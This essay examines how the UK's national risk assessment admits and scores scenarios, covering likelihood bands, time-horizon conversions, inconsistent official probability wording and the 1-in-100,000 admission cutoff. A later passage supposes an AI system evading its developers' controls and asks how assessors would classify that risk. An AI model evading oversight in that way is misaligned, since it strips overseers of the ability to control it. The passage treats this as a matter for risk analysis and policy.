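# Probability cutoffs in government risk assessment and the case of low-probability catastrophes

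## How a national risk assessment works

In a national risk assessment, a government periodically lists, describes and ranks the most serious emergencies the country could face. Typical entries are floods, heatwaves, pandemics, terrorist attacks and the failure of the electricity grid. Officials judge how likely each emergency is and how much harm it would do, and emergency planners use the results to decide what to prepare for. Because no government can plan in detail for everything that might go wrong, the assessment covers only some scenarios, and one can be left out for being too unlikely.

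The United Kingdom keeps a classified internal assessment, the National Security Risk Assessment (NSRA), and a public version, the National Risk Register (NRR). The government has issued the NRR since 2008 for emergency planners, businesses and voluntary organisations. The current edition, the UK government's *National Risk Register 2026* (2026), came out on 14 July 2026. In *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026), the government counted 87 standalone risks and 8 linked scenarios, for a total of 95 entries.

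The list changes between editions. In *Risk of democratic interference added to National Risk Register*, Britain's Cabinet Office announced seven additions in 2026, including cyber attacks on water infrastructure and on police systems. It also removed the disruption of Russian gas supplies, because Britain now relies less on Russian gas. The announcement described the register as a planning tool, not a prediction. An entry means that officials think the emergency is worth preparing for, not necessarily that they expect it.

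### Who writes it and what planners do with it

The department that deals with a subject day to day "owns" the related risks and must estimate their likelihood and impact by a common method, according to the Cabinet Office's *The UK Government Resilience Action Plan* (2026). Panels of technical and scientific experts, each under an independent chair, then review the departments' work. A central unit, the COBR Directorate, has led the wider system since 2025. For the full assessment that it finished in autumn 2022, the government drew on 25,000 pieces of data and hundreds of experts, according to the UK government's *National Risk Register* (2023).

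Older official guidance, which the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) published among its evidence, describes the steps for adding a risk. The department proposing it first wrote a rationale with references. A steering group from across government then considered whether the scenario had consequences that no existing entry covered, whether it was much more likely than entries with similar consequences, and where it would probably rank. The detailed assessment came only after this review. The owning department settled the details of the scenario, consulted specialists and filled in a spreadsheet of likelihoods and harms, which the central team turned into scores.

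Planners use the scores to divide their effort. Under the same guidance, the highest-ranked risks were likely to need their own plans, while more generic plans could cover the consequences of the rest. Generic planning works because different emergencies do similar damage. A cyber attack and a storm can both cut off a hospital's power, and the hospital needs a generator in either case. The government therefore maintains stockpiles and response teams that it can use whatever the cause. England also has 38 Local Resilience Forums, partnerships of emergency services, councils and health providers that write their own local registers. The forum for Cumbria, a rural county, prioritises fuel deliveries to remote communities, while the one for Kent and Medway focuses on the area's international transport links.

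Because planners rely on consequences that scenarios share, leaving a scenario off the list does little harm if a listed one would cause roughly the same kind and amount of damage. The existing plans already cover much of it. But if the omitted scenario's consequences have no counterpart on the list, nobody has planned for them.

A known weakness of the method is its treatment of combined risks. Under the older guidance, officials noted which risks might cause or worsen one another but scored only single events. In November 2026, the House of Lords National Resilience Committee's *Are we ready?* (2026) similarly criticized current resilience plans as largely out of date because they address one emergency at a time rather than several that happen together or set each other off.

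### Risk, scenario, likelihood and impact

In a national risk assessment, a *risk* is a type of emergency, such as a pandemic or river flooding. A *scenario* is one version of that emergency, with a stated size and duration. The British scenario for river flooding is a two-week flood in a large urban area that cuts off electricity and telecommunications for several weeks. The government assesses each risk using its reasonable worst-case scenario, which is the worst plausible version left after officials exclude highly unlikely ones. When versions of a risk need different planning, the government assesses more than one, so tidal, river and surface water flooding each have an entry.

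*Likelihood* is the percentage chance that the scenario happens at least once within a fixed period, called the *time horizon*. The horizon is five years for accidents and natural hazards. It is two years for malicious acts, such as terrorist and cyber attacks, because hostile intentions and abilities can change faster than natural hazards do. Departments estimate the chance of a flood or an industrial accident from data, modelling and expert judgement. To estimate the chance of an attack, they weigh the attackers' intent and capability against the target's vulnerability.

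*Impact* is the scale of the harm. Officials score it across seven dimensions: human welfare, essential services, the economy, public behaviour, security, international order and the environment. They then plot each scenario on a five-by-five grid, the risk matrix, with impact on one axis and likelihood on the other. They score the two separately, so a scenario can have a 1 on one axis and a 5 on the other. The likelihood bands below are those of 2026, while the deaths and costs are examples of impact from the UK government's 2023 edition.

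| Score | Likelihood: chance of at least one occurrence within the horizon | Impact: deaths | Impact: economic cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | under 0.2% | 1–8 | millions of pounds |
| 2 | 0.2–1% | 9–40 | tens of millions |
| 3 | 1–5% | 41–200 | hundreds of millions |
| 4 | 5–25% | 201–1,000 | billions |
| 5 | over 25% | over 1,000 | tens of billions |

The likelihood scale rises by a factor of five at each step, and the impact scale by a factor of roughly five for deaths and ten for economic cost. Scales like these make it possible to plot a burst pipeline and a pandemic on the same chart. The top likelihood band starts at only 25 per cent because every risk in the assessment is fairly unlikely.

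A pandemic from an as yet unknown pathogen, "disease X", has the highest impact score in the 2026 register and a likelihood of 5 to 25 per cent over five years. That likelihood is for a specific scenario in which up to half the population falls ill with symptoms. The chance of a pandemic of any size must be higher, and the chance of a much worse one is presumably lower. The probability in the register therefore depends on how severe a scenario officials choose to describe.

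Both scales are open at one end. The top impact score starts just above 1,000 deaths and has no upper limit, so on that measure an accident that kills 1,500 people scores the same as a catastrophe that kills ten million. The matrix marks no lower limit for the bottom likelihood band, so a chance of one in a thousand scores the same as one in twenty thousand. Very unlikely catastrophes belong in the cell that combines the top impact score with the bottom likelihood band, where the matrix doesn't distinguish them by death toll or likelihood.

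### Acute and chronic risks

The register covers acute risks only. An acute risk is a discrete event that needs an emergency response, such as a major fire or a terrorist attack. A chronic risk is a continuing problem that gradually damages the economy, national security or people's way of life over years. The UK government's 2026 guide gives the examples of climate change, antimicrobial resistance (the evolution of germs that survive treatment) and the evolving impact of artificial intelligence.

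The UK government used to list chronic risks alongside emergencies. It removed them from the classified assessment in 2022 and from the public register in 2023, reasoning that emergency planners need a list of emergencies. In July 2025 it published a separate *Chronic Risks Analysis*, which identifies 26 chronic risks and gives no likelihood bands for them. Officials argued that such long-lasting and interconnected problems do not suit assessment by probability. They relied instead on the research literature, workshops on possible futures and maps of how one risk contributes to another.

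Once officials classify a subject as chronic, it has no stated probability, no place on the matrix and no scenario for planners to rehearse, so nobody can say whether it falls above or below a cutoff. Yet a subject can have both a chronic and an acute side. Antimicrobial resistance gradually makes medicines less effective, and it would also make a sudden pandemic deadlier because antibiotics would no longer cure some infections. To identify such links, the government now requires the owners of acute risks to show, at every update, how chronic risks make those acute risks worse.

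### Three kinds of threshold

Discussions of unlikely disasters use the word "threshold" for three different things.

An *admission cutoff* is the probability below which officials leave a scenario out of the assessment, such as the British rule of one chance in 100,000 a year. A *likelihood band* is a range of probabilities that all receive the same score on the matrix, such as the 5 to 25 per cent band in which officials place disease X. An *acceptance limit* is the probability of harm below which a regulator lets an activity go ahead. For example, a regulator might license a chemical plant only if the plant's yearly chance of killing any given neighbour is under one in a million.

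If new evidence cuts a scenario's likelihood from 0.3 to 0.1 per cent, the scenario drops into a lower probability band and moves one column along the matrix, but it keeps its entry, its owner and its place in the plans. A scenario below an admission cutoff has none of these, and its consequences may never be scored.

The acceptance limit is the easiest to mistake for an admission cutoff, because both are very small official numbers. But a regulator can apply an acceptance limit only after somebody has assessed the risk. In the example, the operator of the chemical plant must first work out how the plant could kill people and how often, down to one in a million, and the regulator must find the calculation credible. So a regulator's tolerance of one-in-a-million risks is no reason for a government to leave such risks unexamined. The two numbers may also measure different things, since the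 plant's limit concerns the death of one particular person, while a national admission cutoff concerns an event that could kill thousands.

### Converting between time horizons

Official probabilities come per year, per two years or per five years, and forecasts of catastrophe often come per century. To compare them, suppose that a scenario has the same probability *p* in every year and that one year's outcome does not affect the next. The chance that it does not happen in a given year is 1 − *p*. The chance that it fails to happen *n* years running is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *n* times. The chance *P* that it happens at least once is whatever remains:

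P = 1 − (1 − p)^n

If an event has an annual chance of 1 in 100,000, then *p* = 0.00001. The chance that it happens at least once in five years is P = 1 − 0.99999^5, or about 0.005 per cent. Over a century, P = 1 − 0.99999^100, or about 0.1 per cent. For probabilities this small, multiplying the annual figure by the number of years gives almost the same answer. For larger ones, multiplying overstates the chance. An annual chance of 5 per cent comes to 64 per cent over twenty years, but multiplying gives 100 per cent.

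The formula can also convert the matrix's bands back into annual chances. The upper edge of the lowest band, 0.2 per cent over five years, is an annual chance of about 1 in 2,500. A scenario with an annual chance of 1 in 100,000 is about forty times less likely but gets the same score. A flood reaches the top band once its annual chance passes 5.6 per cent, whereas a terrorist attack, which is assessed over two years, must pass 13.4 per cent. The UK government adopted a single scale so that users could compare malicious and non-malicious risks like for like, but the same score can represent different annual chances for the two kinds of risk.

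A more serious difficulty is the assumption that *p* stays constant. It is reasonable for earthquakes and tolerable for many industrial accidents, but it fails when most of the danger falls within a few years, as it might during an international crisis or while a hazardous technology is new and its safeguards are immature. Suppose that a disaster has a 0.1 per cent chance of happening this century, all of it within one five-year period. The average over the century is 1 in 100,000 a year, but the risk is about 1 in 5,000 a year during the dangerous period, twenty times higher, and zero otherwise. An official who spread the risk evenly would badly understate it in the only years when preparation could help. An official could as easily overstate the risk by extending the peak rate over a hundred years, which would give 2 per cent, twenty times too much. Assessors therefore cannot tell from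 a forecast for a century whether a scenario passes an annual cutoff unless the forecaster also says when the danger falls.

A probability cutoff for admitting scenarios to the assessment does not account for severity. If it is applied strictly, an accident that would kill a thousand people and an equally improbable catastrophe that would kill most of the population are either both included or both excluded. Should a government leave out a scenario because it is very unlikely, however bad it would be?

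## What "extremely unlikely" means in numbers

Officials often describe the likelihood of a disaster in words, and several public bodies have published the numbers their words stand for, but these numbers differ from one body to another. An accident with an annual chance of 1 in 1,000 is "extremely unlikely" to an Irish emergency planner but "unlikely" to an American nuclear safety analyst. Some of the scales also measure different things.

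### Four official scales

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate science, gives its authors a fixed list of terms for probability. *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) defines "very unlikely" as a probability of 0 to 10 per cent, "extremely unlikely" as 0 to 5 per cent and "exceptionally unlikely" as 0 to 1 per cent. All three ranges start at zero, so an outcome with a one-in-a-million chance fits each of them.

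British intelligence analysts express probability using a list of terms called the Probability Yardstick. According to the UK government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025), a "remote chance" is anything above zero up to about 5 per cent, and "highly unlikely" is about 10 to 20 per cent. Analysts use words rather than numbers because few of their judgements come from quantitative data, and a figure such as 55 per cent would look more precise than it is. The UK government's *PHIA common analytical standards* require them to explain any probability wording that is not on the yardstick.

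The National Risk Register uses the same labels. The UK Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology* (2023) matches the register's five likelihood scores to the yardstick, though apparently with different boundaries. The Record, a cybersecurity news site, gave these as 0 to 5 per cent for a "remote chance" and 5 to 25 per cent for "highly unlikely". On those figures, the three lowest scores on the matrix all count as a "remote chance". Disease X is rated "highly unlikely", which is the second-highest likelihood score available, though few readers would guess that from the phrase.

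Ireland completes a national risk assessment every three years, according to RTÉ's *Here are the top 5 risks facing Ireland in the coming years*. Irish emergency-management guidance defines likelihood by return period, the average time between occurrences. An "extremely unlikely" event happens once every 500 years or less often, and a "very unlikely" one happens once every 100 to 500 years. A 500-year return period means an annual chance of about 0.2 per cent.

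Of these scales, the US Department of Energy's covers the rarest events. Its 2014 safety standard applies to nuclear facilities other than reactors, such as plants that process radioactive waste. Contractors must estimate how likely each accident would be without any safety controls. The department calls an accident "extremely unlikely" if its annual chance is between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in a million, and "beyond extremely unlikely" if it is rarer than that. The department's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs) for DOE-STD-3009-2014* (updated June 2026) still treats the standard as current.

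| Scale | Term | Official range | Period | Annual equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IPCC | extremely unlikely | 0–5% | none | none |
| IPCC | exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% | none | none |
| UK intelligence yardstick | highly unlikely | about 10–20% | none fixed | depends on the period in the assessment |
| UK intelligence yardstick | remote chance | above 0 to about 5% | none fixed | depends on the period in the assessment |
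| Irish emergency management | extremely unlikely | once in 500 years or more rarely | return period | 1 in 500 or less |
| US Department of Energy | extremely unlikely | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000,000 | one year | the same |
| US Department of Energy | beyond extremely unlikely | under 1 in 1,000,000 | one year | the same |

In the Irish row, the most probable "extremely unlikely" event is 20 times as likely as the most probable event in the American class of that name, and 2,000 times as likely as the least probable. British terms can differ even more from the American ones. A "remote chance" of 5 per cent over five years is slightly over 1 per cent a year, which would put the event in the Department of Energy's class of "anticipated" accidents, which may happen several times in a facility's life. Aviation regulators reserve "extremely improbable" for failures much rarer than any of these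 upper limits.

Definitions in plain words do not help much. The American standard describes an "unlikely" accident as one that nobody anticipates during the facility's lifetime, and an "extremely unlikely" accident as one that will probably not occur during it. A reader with only these descriptions could easily put them in the wrong order. "Probably not" is also a considerable understatement, because even at the top of the "extremely unlikely" class, the chance of an accident over a fifty-year lifetime is about 0.5 per cent.

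The American figures also apply to one accident at one facility. If a country had a hundred similar plants, each with an independent 1 in 100,000 annual chance of the same accident, the chance of at least one accident would be about 1 in 1,000 a year. Copying the figure for one plant into a national register would understate the risk about a hundredfold.

### Why the IPCC's percentages have no annual equivalent

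An annual chance describes something that can happen in one year and not in another, but many of the IPCC's statements concern fixed facts that scientists do not know exactly. For instance, its fifth assessment report judged it extremely unlikely that climate sensitivity, the warming that would eventually follow a doubling of carbon dioxide in the atmosphere, is below 1 °C. Whether that is true does not change from year to year. The 5 per cent measures scientists' uncertainty about it, so dividing the figure by a number of years would be meaningless.

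Mastrandrea and colleagues defined the IPCC's term "confidence" as a judgement of the quality of the evidence and of how far experts agree, on a scale from "very low" to "very high". They told IPCC authors not to read it as a probability, which is what scientists' "confidence" might mean in ordinary English.

Some of the IPCC's statements describe events, and these may specify a period. In its 2007 report, the panel called it very unlikely that the ocean's overturning circulation, the system of currents that carries heat northward in the Atlantic, would change abruptly during the 21st century. If the chance is at most 10 per cent over a hundred years and is the same every year, the annual chance is at most about 1 in 950. A constant annual chance is doubtful, because the planet will be warmer at the end of the century than at the start.

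There is also some doubt about what kind of probability the panel reports. In *Interpreting the Probabilistic Language in IPCC Reports*, Dethier (2023) pointed out that IPCC authors calculate likelihoods with both frequentist statistics, which treat probability as how often something would occur in repeated trials, and Bayesian statistics, which treat it as a degree of belief. Because they mix the two, Dethier argued, a likelihood shows only how compatible the evidence is with a hypothesis under the method they used. If that is right, even an IPCC statement with a clear time period needs some interpretation before it can be compared with a cutoff.

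### How readers interpret the words

A published scale helps only if readers know and apply it. The psychologist David Budescu has tested whether they do so with the IPCC's terms in a series of experiments. *Improving Communication of Uncertainty* (Budescu, Broomell and Por, 2009) reports the first, in which 223 volunteers from the University of Illinois community, 60 per cent of them students, read 13 sentences from the IPCC's 2007 report, some slightly altered. For each sentence, the volunteers gave their best estimate of the probability its authors had in mind, and the lowest and highest values they thought consistent with the authors' meaning.

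One group saw only the sentences. A second could open the IPCC's table of terms and numbers at any time. A third saw the IPCC's own range next to the term in every sentence, and a fourth saw a narrower range there.

"Very unlikely" officially means a probability under 10 per cent. In the group without the table, only 5 per cent of people gave a range wholly within the official one, and 51 per cent gave a range wholly above it. The table made almost no difference for this term. Among people who could consult it, 8 per cent gave a range wholly within the official one and 52 per cent gave a range wholly above it. The table helped somewhat more across the four main terms together, raising the share of ranges wholly within the official ones from 6 to 14 per cent.

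The grammar of the sentences may explain part of the confusion, but it was probably not the main problem. Budescu and colleagues rewrote four sentences to use each main term equally often, and some of these had double negatives, such as one in which it was very unlikely that heat waves would *not* continue to become more frequent. However, they found no systematic differences between sentences that shared a term.

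Budescu's team repeated the finding in 2012 with a nationally representative sample of Americans, according to Mother Jones' *It Is “Very Likely” That Scientists Are Confusing Us About Global Warming* (2014). *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world* (2014), by Budescu, Por and colleagues, reported a much larger test, with 25 samples of the public in 24 countries and 17 languages. Almost 11,000 people gave valid answers about eight IPCC sentences. The researchers randomly assigned them either to have the translation table or to see the numbers printed in every sentence. In every sample, people read the terms as closer to 50 per cent than the IPCC intended.

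Printing the number helped, but not enough. FERN's *Climate change report undercut by cloudy language* reported that the share of readings that matched the IPCC's meaning rose from 27 to 40 per cent. In *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports*, a summary prepared for the panel, Budescu (2016) reported that the share for "very unlikely" rose from 16 to 32 per cent. About two thirds of the estimates were still above 10 per cent, even though the sentence gave 10 per cent as the limit. Some overestimation is inevitable because nobody can guess below zero, but even a careless reader could have stayed within a limit printed on the screen.

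One explanation is that the official definitions conflict with ordinary usage. In *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis*, Ho, Budescu and colleagues (2015) noted that organisations' word lists vary greatly and that researchers have tested only a few. They set new boundaries based on what the survey's American participants said the phrases mean in daily life. About 40 per cent of British and Australian participants' readings matched these boundaries, against 26 per cent for the IPCC's. The IPCC's range for "very unlikely" was too narrow and too close to zero.

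This improvement makes matters worse for very small probabilities, because a list that follows ordinary speech has to apply "very unlikely" to larger probabilities, further from 1 in 100,000. The British yardstick, whose designers tried to match an average reader's understanding, already starts "highly unlikely" at about 10 per cent. Budescu's experiments did not test any phrase that officially stands for 1 in 100,000, but people who read "very unlikely" as more than one in ten will probably not take "extremely unlikely" to mean a chance thousands of times smaller.

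Readers may also interpret the same likelihood term differently depending on how severe the consequences are, as Mastrandrea and colleagues warned IPCC authors. This is a problem for catastrophes, whose consequences are extreme. Readers may also infer things from a term that are unrelated to its probability. According to *How the UN’s language around climate change risks is ‘eroding’ public trust* (2025), a University of Essex survey of more than 4,000 British residents found that some IPCC terms made scientists seem divided and their predictions implausible.

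### "Highly unlikely" and the British cutoff

British officials use "highly unlikely" in several ways. On the intelligence yardstick, it means about 10 to 20 per cent. On the public scale of terrorism threat levels, it describes an attack at the lowest level, "low". ProtectUK's *Terrorism threat levels* (2026) gives no percentage or time period for it. In the risk register's method, it describes the versions of a risk that a reasonable worst-case scenario leaves out. Officials cannot mean 5 to 25 per cent there, because they would then have to discard most of the scenarios in the register.

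The guidance on admitting risks to the classified assessment, published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, requires a "credible possibility" that a risk will occur. In general, this means evidence of at least a 1 in 100,000 chance in the next year. On a scale where each step is a factor of ten, that figure falls in the middle of the American "extremely unlikely" class. Some accidents in that class can therefore meet the British cutoff while others fall below it.

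*Future risks of frontier AI* (2025), a UK government paper, uses such phrases without a scale. The Government Office for Science wrote it in 2023 after consulting more than 50 experts, and labelled it as not a statement of government policy. The paper found too little evidence to rule out that frontier AI, its term for the most capable general-purpose systems, could threaten humanity's existence. Its summary added that "many experts see this as highly unlikely", while the main text refers to a "very low likelihood". Neither passage gives a number or a period.

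If the experts were using the yardstick and thinking of the next hundred years, they meant a chance of 10 to 20 per cent. Spread evenly over the century, that is between about 1 in 950 and 1 in 450 a year, at least a hundred times the cutoff. If they meant what an American nuclear analyst means by "beyond extremely unlikely", the chance is under 1 in a million a year, less than a tenth of the cutoff. The sentence fits both readings, and different experts may well have had different ones in mind.

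The statement about the evidence does not show which side of the cutoff the experts' opinions fell on either. The cutoff requires positive evidence that a risk is likely enough. The paper reported only that the evidence was not enough to rule out the threat, which would be true whether the best estimate was one in ten or one in ten million. To find out, officials would have had to ask each expert for a percentage and a date.

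## The British cutoff of one in 100,000

The 1 in 100,000 figure comes from a restricted paper in which the Cabinet Office told departments how to compile the NSRA. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry published parts of it as evidence. The published version has no date, but its contents fit only the 2019 edition. It describes a single assessment covering civil emergencies and wider threats to national security, with a two-year horizon and seven dimensions of impact. In *Corporate Witness Statement of Roger Hargreaves* (2023), the director of the government's crisis unit said that officials scored only five dimensions in 2016, merged two older assessments in 2019 and revised the method for 2022. The 2022 revision lengthened the horizon for accidents and natural hazards to five years and dropped chronic risks, which the undated paper still covers.

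### The four tests for admission

Departments keep their own long risk registers. To reduce these to a national list, officials ask what type of risk a scenario is, how likely it is, how much harm it would do and whether it can represent similar scenarios.

A catastrophe easily passes the test of type, which requires a scenario to be a civil emergency under the Civil Contingencies Act 2004 or to pose some other serious threat to national security. The Cabinet Office's *National Risk Register of Civil Emergencies* (2013) explained that the Act covers events that threaten serious damage to human welfare or the environment somewhere in the country, as well as war and terrorism. Damage to human welfare includes deaths, homelessness and interruptions to supplies of food, water, money or fuel.

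The likelihood test requires evidence that an accident or natural hazard has at least a 1 in 100,000 chance of happening in the next year, but attacks have a different rule.

The impact test requires considerable harm and a major challenge for responders. A scenario that scores zero in several categories of impact will probably fail. Officials also ask departments for generic scenarios, to try to avoid listing several with very similar consequences. For example, an earlier method paper from the Cabinet Office (2024), written around 2016 but made public only through the inquiry, explains that one entry for an explosive attack on a crowded place can cover both a shopping centre and a busy street, because the deaths, injuries and rubble would be much the same.

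A scenario must pass separate tests for likelihood and impact, so greater harm does not lower the required probability. The wording leaves officials some discretion, since they use the thresholds "broadly" and the number applies "in general". They could presumably admit a scenario slightly below the cutoff if they thought it important, but the criteria give no rule for doing so.

The result also depends on which probability officials use. The admission test refers to the chance of an "event", whereas the grounds for exclusion refer to the chance of the reasonable worst-case scenario. Suppose harmful volcanic eruptions have an annual chance of 1 in 10,000, and the severe version that officials choose for planning has a chance of 1 in 200,000. The event is above the cutoff of 1 in 100,000, but the scenario is below it.

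Dividing a danger into narrower scenarios can have the same effect. If ten distinct accidents each have an annual chance of 1 in 200,000, all ten fall below the cutoff. A generic scenario covering all ten would pass easily, because the chance that at least one of them happens in a year is about 1 in 20,000. The Cabinet Office acknowledged a related problem with the grouped risks in its *2019 National Security Risk Assessment*. A specific outbreak of foot-and-mouth disease might be unlikely, but an outbreak of some exotic animal disease was much more likely.

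### Where the number came from

The government once published its cutoff openly. In the Cabinet Office's *National Risk Register of Civil Emergencies chapter 1* (2015), officials stated that they included only emergencies with at least a 1 in 20,000 chance of happening within five years. The method paper from around 2016 has the same figure for hazards. Spread evenly over the five years, it is a chance of 1 in 100,000 a year:

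1/20,000 ÷ 5 = 1/100,000

The 2019 number is therefore probably the old cutoff restated for a single year, after officials shortened the horizon from five years to two. The Cabinet Office gave no reason for choosing 1 in 20,000 when it published the figure in 2015.

The older figure also helps to resolve a mistake in the 2019 criteria, which give 1 in 100,000 as "0.00001%" in the grounds for exclusion. That probability is 0.00001 as a decimal but 0.001 as a percentage. Taken literally, the printed figure is 1 in 10 million, which would admit scenarios a hundred times rarer. The earlier cutoff was also 1 in 100,000, which suggests that officials meant that figure and added the percentage sign by accident.

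The criteria are also inconsistent about the period. The admission test covers the next year, but the grounds for exclusion refer to "the next one to two years". A scenario with an annual chance of 1 in 150,000 has a chance of about 1 in 75,000 over two years. It would fail the one-year test, but its two-year chance would be too high to exclude it. This ambiguity changes the cutoff by at most a factor of two, which is small compared with the uncertainty in most estimates of such rare events.

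The public risk matrix used to show the cutoff. In 2013 its lowest band for hazards ran from 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 2,000 over five years, and the lower limit matched the cutoff that the Cabinet Office stated two years later. Today's lowest band has no printed lower limit, so readers can't see where the list stops. If the old cutoff still applies, the band measures the rarest risks more coarsely, covering a factor of 40 compared with a factor of ten in 2013.

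### Attackers need no probability

A malicious act can enter the assessment without any estimate of its probability. The 2019 criteria require credible evidence that potential perpetrators have the intent and the capability to carry out that type of attack, and that the country is vulnerable to it. Under the arrangements of around 2016, the Joint Terrorism Analysis Centre, a government body, agreed the scores for intent and capability, and a separate centre did so for cyber attacks. The agency that advised on protecting infrastructure at the time usually judged vulnerability.

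A separate rule makes sense because intelligence officers may know that a group wants a weapon and has tried to buy the parts, but have no long record of similar attacks from which to calculate a frequency. Attackers also adapt to defences, so even a long record might mislead. The rule also lets planners consider very unlikely attacks with extreme consequences. In 2013 the Cabinet Office judged the chance that terrorists would obtain a working nuclear device or an effective biological weapon for mass attack to be "low but not negligible". It still counted catastrophic terrorism among its highest priorities.

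The same reasoning could apply to some accidents, but the criteria do not allow for this. For example, a dangerous pathogen could cause the same epidemic whether it escaped from a laboratory by accident or a terrorist stole and released it. Officials need evidence about the terrorist and the laboratory's security for the theft, but for the accidental escape they need evidence that its annual chance is at least 1 in 100,000, even if nothing like it has happened before.

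An AI system that acts outside anyone's control fits neither rule well. In 2019 the Cabinet Office defined a malicious risk as one that a person or group specifically intends to carry out. Risks with no human intent are non-malicious. Deliberately releasing a harmful AI system would therefore count as malicious, but if a system evaded its developers' controls, there would be no human perpetrator, and officials would have to apply the numerical test they use for floods and industrial accidents.

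However, floods and most kinds of industrial accident have happened before, and in 2019 officials based the likelihoods of non-malicious risks mainly on past events and models. They would have no past cases to use for an unprecedented loss of control over an AI system. They might instead have evidence about what the system can do, how it behaves in tests and whether the defences against it would hold. Similar evidence about a terrorist group could be enough to include an attack in the assessment, but for the AI system officials would first have to convert the evidence into a probability, and experts' estimates could vary enormously.

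The test for attackers may need to change before it is applied to AI systems. Investigators can sometimes establish a person's intent from messages or purchases, but it is harder to infer from a laboratory test how an AI system will behave elsewhere. A test without a numerical cutoff may also be too permissive. The Cabinet Office noted in 2019 that its intelligence methods tended to place malicious risks towards the likelier end of the matrix, although officials usually had less confidence in those judgements.

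According to the UK Cabinet Office's published method, officials have combined intent, capability and vulnerability into a percentage since 2022. They could therefore use the same numerical cutoff for attacks and accidents, but the Cabinet Office did not say whether it does.

### Risks under review

Scenarios that fail the tests go on a list of "risks under review", which officials are meant to reconsider later. The 2019 criteria give five possible reasons for putting a scenario there:

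- Its impact would not be large enough to challenge central government.
- Its reasonable worst-case scenario has less than a 1 in 100,000 chance of occurring.
- Its impact would resemble that of a more likely risk.
- Its description is too specific for officials to complete parts of the assessment.
- There is too little evidence to assess it.

The list therefore includes both dangers that officials have found to be small or rare and dangers that they do not yet understand. A scenario's being on the list is not evidence that it is unlikely. An emerging danger might be there only because nobody has collected data on it.

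Most of the list in the 2019 assessment is hidden in the inquiry's version. One visible entry is an animal disease that could spread to people through carriers such as insects. The environment department was still developing a scenario for it. Outsiders therefore cannot check which possible catastrophes officials have considered, or why they set them aside.

In 2013 the Cabinet Office had about 80 types of event in its classified assessment and another 40 or so on a reserve list. In that year's edition, it named significant asteroid strikes on a populated area, significant earthquakes in Britain, and plant disease with serious consequences for people as risks it had excluded for being too unlikely or not harmful enough. It did not say which reason applied to each risk. Exclusion can evidently be temporary, since ten years later the UK government included earthquakes and two plant pests in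 the public register, though not asteroids.

### How an exclusion affects the plans

Planning for shared consequences protects against an unlisted emergency only up to the level of harm that officials prepare for. They set a planning assumption for each common consequence, such as the number of deaths or the length of a power cut. According to Hargreaves, they base it on the "driver" risk, the listed risk that would cause the most severe form of that consequence. In 2019 the driver for deaths was an influenza-type pandemic, which was assumed to cause 820,000 more deaths than normal. Leaving out a scenario that would kill 100,000 people would not change the planning assumption for deaths, which is already higher. But if officials left out one that would kill five million, they would prepare for about a sixth of those deaths.

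The probability cutoff therefore matters most when it excludes a scenario worse than anything on the list, because that scenario would have set the scale of preparations. General preparations would still help somewhat, but planners would have had no reason to make them large enough.

### Whether the cutoff still applies

The UK government's more recent descriptions of its method leave out the one in 100,000 cutoff. In 2023, it referred to a "threshold for inclusion" in the public register, but described it in terms of a substantial national impact, with no minimum probability. The method chapter for that edition, based on the revised 2022 assessment, doesn't give one either. The government's guide to the 2026 register describes every listed risk as a realistic possibility with a national impact.

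| Date | Minimum likelihood for hazards | Annual equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 register | lowest band starts at 1 in 20,000 over five years | 1 in 100,000 |
| 2015 register | 1 in 20,000 over five years | 1 in 100,000 |
| method paper of about 2016 | 1 in 20,000 over five years | 1 in 100,000 |
| 2019 method | generally 1 in 100,000 in the next year | the same |
| 2022 method, as published in 2023 | none given | unknown |
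| 2026 guide | none given | unknown |

Officials may have kept the cutoff of 1 in 100,000 in the classified method, changed it or replaced it with a judgement. It survived the 2019 merger, so it is plausible that they kept it. However, the government described the 2022 changes as its most substantial review of the assessment since the NSRA began, so this is far from certain. The figure is best treated as the 2019 rule, since its status in the 2022, 2025 and 2026 assessments is unconfirmed.

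### Hilton's criticism

Sam Hilton, a research affiliate at the University of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, criticised the cutoff in *Written evidence (RSK0092)* to a House of Lords committee in February 2021. Hilton based the evidence partly on interviews with a dozen current and former civil servants. Hilton thought Britain assessed risks better than most countries and acknowledged that officials considered scenarios below the cutoff, but objected to leaving those scenarios out of the final document.

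Hilton argued that some of these scenarios could kill millions of people in Britain and yet be cheap to prepare for. He gave the example of a volcanic eruption large enough to stop food production worldwide, which he put at 1 in 100,000 a year. The government could prepare by storing mushroom spores and bacteria that can be grown on wood for food. But the rule admits scenarios with *at least* that probability, so this eruption would just pass. The example better illustrates how arbitrary the result can be. If geologists revised the estimate to 1 in 110,000, the eruption would fail the test, although its consequences and the cost of preparing would be the same.

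Hilton's objection about uncertainty is stronger. A cutoff requires a reasonably accurate estimate, and for some risks nobody can provide one. Assessors must then exclude risks based on what Hilton called "extremely speculative estimates of likelihood". Declining to guess would not help such a risk qualify, because insufficient evidence is itself a reason to put it under review.

Hilton also called the cutoff inconsistent with the care that regulators take elsewhere. Britain's Health and Safety Executive, which regulates workplace safety, had asked nuclear power stations to keep the risk of death for any member of the public below 1 in 100,000 a year. But the nuclear figure is a limit on the acceptable risk to one person. An event with a 1 in 100,000 annual chance of killing everyone in the country would expose each person to that same risk, so the two figures agree if only individual risk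 counts. They are inconsistent only if it matters how many people would die together, or whether anyone has to study the danger first.

Hilton also argued that the assessment, by looking only two years ahead, missed dangers that were unlikely now but would grow, such as those from new technologies. The government has since returned to a five-year horizon for non-malicious risks. But if the likelihood test still refers to the next year, the longer horizon does little to bring such risks into the assessment, because a technology that will become dangerous in three years poses almost no danger in the next twelve months.

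Hilton proposed including low-probability and emerging risks, and giving more weight to *vulnerability*, meaning how badly a danger would affect the country given its present defences. Some businesses assess risks this way because they distrust uncertain estimates of likelihood. The proposal would extend part of officials' existing reasoning about attackers to accidents and new technologies. However, a country is vulnerable to countless imaginable disasters, so officials would still need some test of a danger's credibility to produce a short list.

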